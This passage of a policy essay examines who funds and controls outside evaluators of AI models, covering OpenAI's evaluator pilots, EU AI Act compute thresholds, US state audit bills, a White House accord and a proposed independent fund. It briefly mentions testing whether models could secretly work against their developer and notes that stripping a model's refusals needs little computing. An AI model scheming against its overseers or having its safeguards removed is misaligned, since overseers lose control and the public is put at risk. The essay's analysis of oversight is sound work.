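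Anthropic gives other evaluators less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needed approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo has six people working there for four months on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against it.
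- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI is providing computing power for the tests. METR's policy is to take no fee, but it is unclear whether OpenAI is paying the other three.

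thezvi welcomes the pilots but thinks they give evaluators far less access than an employee has. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can speak only to certain staff, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He adds that staff have a further reason to be cautious, because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

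At the start of December, METR had been inside Anthropic for about six weeks, and the OpenAI pilots had barely begun. Apollo Research's four months would end around March 2027. It has promised public reports that explain what it could not examine, so outsiders will have some basis for judging its access.

An open-weight developer could use the same arrangement before release. OpenAI did something more limited with gpt-oss, inviting outsiders to review its worst-case test but not to repeat it, because few organisations outside the big developers have the necessary computing and expertise. The reviewers persuaded OpenAI to change some of its methods, and it published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Özcan and colleagues' complaint about a lack of outside oversight is still fair, since OpenAI had the final say.

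### What Europe makes developers pay for

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to businesses that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A developer that releases a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and details of its architecture and use, does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators and businesses. It still has to deal with copyright and summarise its training data. The exemption saves the developer money, but the documentation includes information the pharmacy would want before deploying the model.

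The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Open-weight developers have to pay for all of this, just as closed developers do.

A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

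6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, so it falls below the threshold. One that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it.

The Act allows developers to do the required tests themselves. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also asks for independent external evaluators. A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and can't find anyone qualified. A shortage of evaluators therefore makes it easier to qualify for the second exception. The code also asks developers to give some outside evaluators free access after launch. Meta did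 not sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

Suppose a company with 12 employees fine-tunes the 30-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of pharmacy conversations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This company uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, one 200,000th of the original amount, so it has no duties as a provider of the model. (Other parts of the Act could still apply to its product.)

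That is reasonable for a small business, but removing a model's refusals, as the Financial Times reporters did, also uses far too little computing to reach the threshold.

### Audits in Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, starting in 2028, of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The developers presumably pay for them. If an audit cost a hypothetical $5 million, that would be about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and about 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer just above the threshold.

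Z.ai would pay nothing because its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. A revenue threshold protects small companies from a cost they can't afford, but it is a poor measure of danger for open-weight developers. A developer that gives away a powerful model earns less from it, but the model can do as much damage as one that earns billions.

California lawmakers introduced two bills on AI auditing in 2025. As introduced, AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would allow the public to report auditors' misconduct. It would not require developers to buy audits, so they would bear its cost mainly through the prices auditors charge.

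SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could use a model's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to pay for an evaluation, because a certificate would reduce L, the losses they face after an accident. They would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could counter this only by withdrawing approval from certifiers that were too lenient.

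Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord does not specify who pays, how much the auditor can see or whom it reports to, according to CNBC.

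| Measure | Large closed developer | Large open-weight developer | Small company modifying an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Pays for documentation and, above the threshold, safety tests | The same above the threshold; below it, a free licence removes some paperwork | Usually no duties as a provider |
| Illinois SB 315 | Pays for an annual audit | Pays only if its revenue exceeds $500 million | Pays nothing |
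| California AB 1405 | May pay higher audit prices | May pay higher audit prices | Pays nothing unless it has an audit |
| California SB 813 | Can buy a certificate to reduce its legal risk | Can buy one, but it may mean little after others alter the model | Can buy one, if it can afford the price |
| White House accord | Has promised an outside audit if it signed | The same; Meta and NVIDIA signed, Chinese developers did not | Has promised nothing |

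Meta is the clearest example of a large open-weight developer to which these measures apply. It meets Illinois's revenue threshold and has signed the accord, and Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for Europe's open-source exemption because its licence restricts commercial use. Moonshot, Z.ai and the small pharmacy supplier escape most of the American measures for very different reasons.

### Developers' money without developers' choice

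An evaluator that depends on fees from the developers it evaluates has a reason to be lenient. If five developers pay it equal fees, losing one cuts its income by 20 per cent. A developer doesn't have to demand a favourable report to exert pressure, because it can decline to renew the contract.

Without developers' money, there may not be enough evaluation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, and its donors can change their priorities. Irregular raised $80 million, nearly five times what METR received from the Audacious Project, but its investors will expect a return.

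METR's footnote shows that unpaid work isn't fully independent either. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Both companies can also decide how long those evaluators stay. The power to choose, admit and silence an evaluator seems to matter at least as much to independence as the fee. A well-paid evaluator with a fixed term and a right to publish could be more independent than an unpaid one that needs an invitation.

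Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the two differ in a way that counts against Anthropic's own arrangement. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges national banks for their supervision, but it employs the examiners, and a bank can't replace examiners it dislikes.

AI evaluation could work the same way. If each of the six companies that signed the accord paid $10 million a year into a fund, the fund would receive $60 million a year, about six times the AI Safety Fund's starting amount. A body independent of the companies could assign the evaluators and publish their reports. Developers could not reward or punish particular evaluators, and the non-profits would not have to ask donors to pay for inspecting rich companies.

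Contributions to such a fund would probably have to be required by law, because a voluntary contributor could leave after a bad report. The audits might also reveal less than the public expects. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described the evaluation of systems with several agents as "a mess". Requiring annual audits before the methods are good enough could produce a steady supply of certificates that are weak evidence of safety. Some of the money should therefore pay for better tests, as Anthropic's 2024 programme set out to do, and the results should be published.

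The fund could also pay to test open-weight models whose developers contribute nothing, but an evaluator could test a model before release only if the developer shared the weights.
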